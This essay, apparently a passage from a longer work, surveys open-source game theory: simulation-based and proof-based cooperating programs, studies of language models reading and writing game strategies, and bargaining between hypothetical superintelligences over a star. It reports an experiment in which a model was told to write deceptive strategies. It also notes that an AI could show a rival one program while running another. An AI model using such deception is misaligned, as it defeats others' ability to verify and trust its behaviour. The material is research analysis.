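A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against one that behaves identically but contains an extra comment. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run their opponent's code instead of comparing texts. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and all the others copy it. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, this takes 20 levels of simulation on average. A program that always defects against it gets an average payoff of 1.2, instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating. With three players, each simulation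 has to run two others, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

Other programs look for proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. Here S is the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. A proof of S would make both copies cooperate, so the theorem applies and both can find the proof.

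A small difference in design can change the result. CupodBot *cooperates* unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It is DupocBot with cooperation and defection swapped, and Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that the two programs must make opposite choices when they meet. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it must be the one that defects, which gives it 5 and CupodBot 0.

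Players may also cooperate without seeing each other's code if they know they are alike. If two copies of the same mind play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such minds can rationally cooperate. Under standard game theory, each should defect because neither choice causes the other. To forecast the result, we would therefore have to know how the minds make decisions as well as what they want.

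### When transparency makes behaviour easier to predict

Once both players have submitted programs that are sure to finish, anyone who can read the programs can run them to find out what will happen. Before that, a forecaster has to predict which programs the players will choose. Transparency can make this harder because it adds cooperation to the possible outcomes without removing defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in definite choices remains one when the players can read each other's code, so two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

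By Tennenholtz's version of the folk theorem, a program equilibrium can produce any result that the players' mixed strategies allow, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could limit it to. Players who can read one another's code can therefore reach in a single round the kinds of results that repeated play makes possible.

In matching pennies, reading each other's code adds no outcome that both players would accept. Their winnings sum to zero, and each can guarantee itself an average of zero by tossing a coin, so zero is the only average that both will accept. But if a program gets its "random" choices from a formula in its own code, the opponent can run the formula and win every time, so the program needs a source of randomness that its opponent can't read.

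Transparency also makes no difference if players can change what their programs do without changing what their opponents see. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the definite-choice equilibria then have the same outcomes as in the original game. This would apply to a superintelligence that could show its rival one program and run another, so sharing code is useful only if the rival can check that the shared code is what will run.

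Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how language models read and write strategies expressed as programs. They asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time even after the researchers had scrambled all the names in the code. They then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs under one of three instructions: maximise its score, maximise it without deception, or maximise it using deception where that helped. In simulated competition between the three types, plain score-maximisers always took over in a game about collecting coins. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest type or the deceptive one could take over, depending on the mixture of types at the start.

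*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in ordinary English. One player can share a sum of money or keep it all, and a language model reads both players' strategies to work out which choice that player's strategy implies. When both players follow the rule "share if and only if the other would share with me", the rule is consistent with both sharing and with both keeping everything. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model and not to the strategies.

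Glass also simulated competition among nine strategies from 2,000 random starting mixtures. In 79.6% of cases, strategies that share conditionally won, and players who share with everyone died out. In the other 20.4%, players who share with everyone survived because others protected them. The main surviving strategies share with one another in both outcomes, so a forecaster could have predicted widespread sharing without knowing which outcome to expect. But the nine strategies are a tiny sample of those that superintelligences might use.

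Even a rough sign of similarity may be enough for cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate.

### A contested star

Suppose two superintelligences reach the same star. One wants to use the star's energy to prove theorems, and the other wants to use it to sustain coral reefs on artificial ocean worlds. Competition may favour minds that expand, but it doesn't determine how two such minds will divide what they both reach.

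Let the whole star be worth 100 to each mind, and a share of it proportionally less. If they fight, the theorem prover has a 60% chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 10. On average, a fight is worth

$$0.6 \times 100 - 10 = 50 \quad \text{to the theorem prover} \qquad 0.4 \times 100 - 10 = 30 \quad \text{to the reef keeper}$$

Any division that gives the theorem prover between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. To predict an exact figure, the forecaster has to add a bargaining rule. The mathematician John Nash proposed one that, in this case, splits the gain from avoiding a fight equally and gives the theorem prover 60. The two minds' goals don't guarantee that they will follow this rule.

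Superintelligences may not reach a bargain. Suppose two of them each commit to demanding a share of a star, and they fight if the demands total more than 100%. Demands of 60% and 40% are in equilibrium, and so are 65% and 35%. Both demanding the whole star is also an equilibrium, because a mind that backed down alone would get nothing, which is worse for it than fighting. The same goals and strengths can therefore lead to either peace or war.

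War becomes more likely if the minds disagree about their strength. If the theorem prover thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 70. If the reef keeper puts its own chance at 60%, it will insist on at least 50, and no division can satisfy both. Sharing their evidence could help, but it might reveal weaknesses to an enemy. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* studies programs that could reduce this risk by making disclosure, as well as cooperation, depend on the other side's program.

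A stalemate is possible if fighting would be ruinous. Suppose a fight would mean a loss of 70 for each side, more than either expects to gain from it, and each has irrevocably committed itself to attack if the other touches the star. Then neither will touch it, and an astronomer who predicted the star's future from stellar theory alone would be right, but only because the two superintelligences had deterred each other.

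The minds could also merge, by building a single successor and handing everything over to it. Agents usually have reason to preserve their goals, but each might expect the successor to achieve more of what it wants than a fight would. They would no longer have to guard against each other, and if they built the successor together, each could check that it had no hidden code. The successor might maximise

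$$U = w\,U_{\text{theorems}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{reefs}}$$

where the weight $w$ comes from the bargain between them. A forecaster would then have only one mind to predict, but she would need to know $w$ and how the value of each goal grows with energy. If both values grow in proportion to energy and $w$ is 0.6, the successor will spend the whole star on theorems, because each unit of energy adds more to $U$ there. The reef keeper would hardly agree to that without getting something elsewhere. If the values instead grow with the logarithm of the energy, the successor will give 60% to theorems and 40% to reefs.

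Two such rivals may rarely be evenly matched. Glass points out that there is no reason to expect civilisations that arise independently to reach spaceflight within a century of each other, and that a century's lead could give one of them overwhelming power. If the theorem prover had a 99% chance of winning and each side still lost 10 by fighting, it would accept no less than 89, and the reef keeper would be better off with nothing than fighting. The forecast would then depend almost entirely on what the stronger mind wanted.

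Between more equal rivals, the resources that fighting would use up determine how precisely anyone can predict a bargain. If the theorem prover has a 60% chance of winning and fighting would use up only 1 unit of each side's resources, both minds will prefer a division to a fight only if the theorem prover's share is between 59 and 61 of the 100 units at stake. The forecaster could then predict the terms of any peace very closely without knowing whether the two minds would agree to one.
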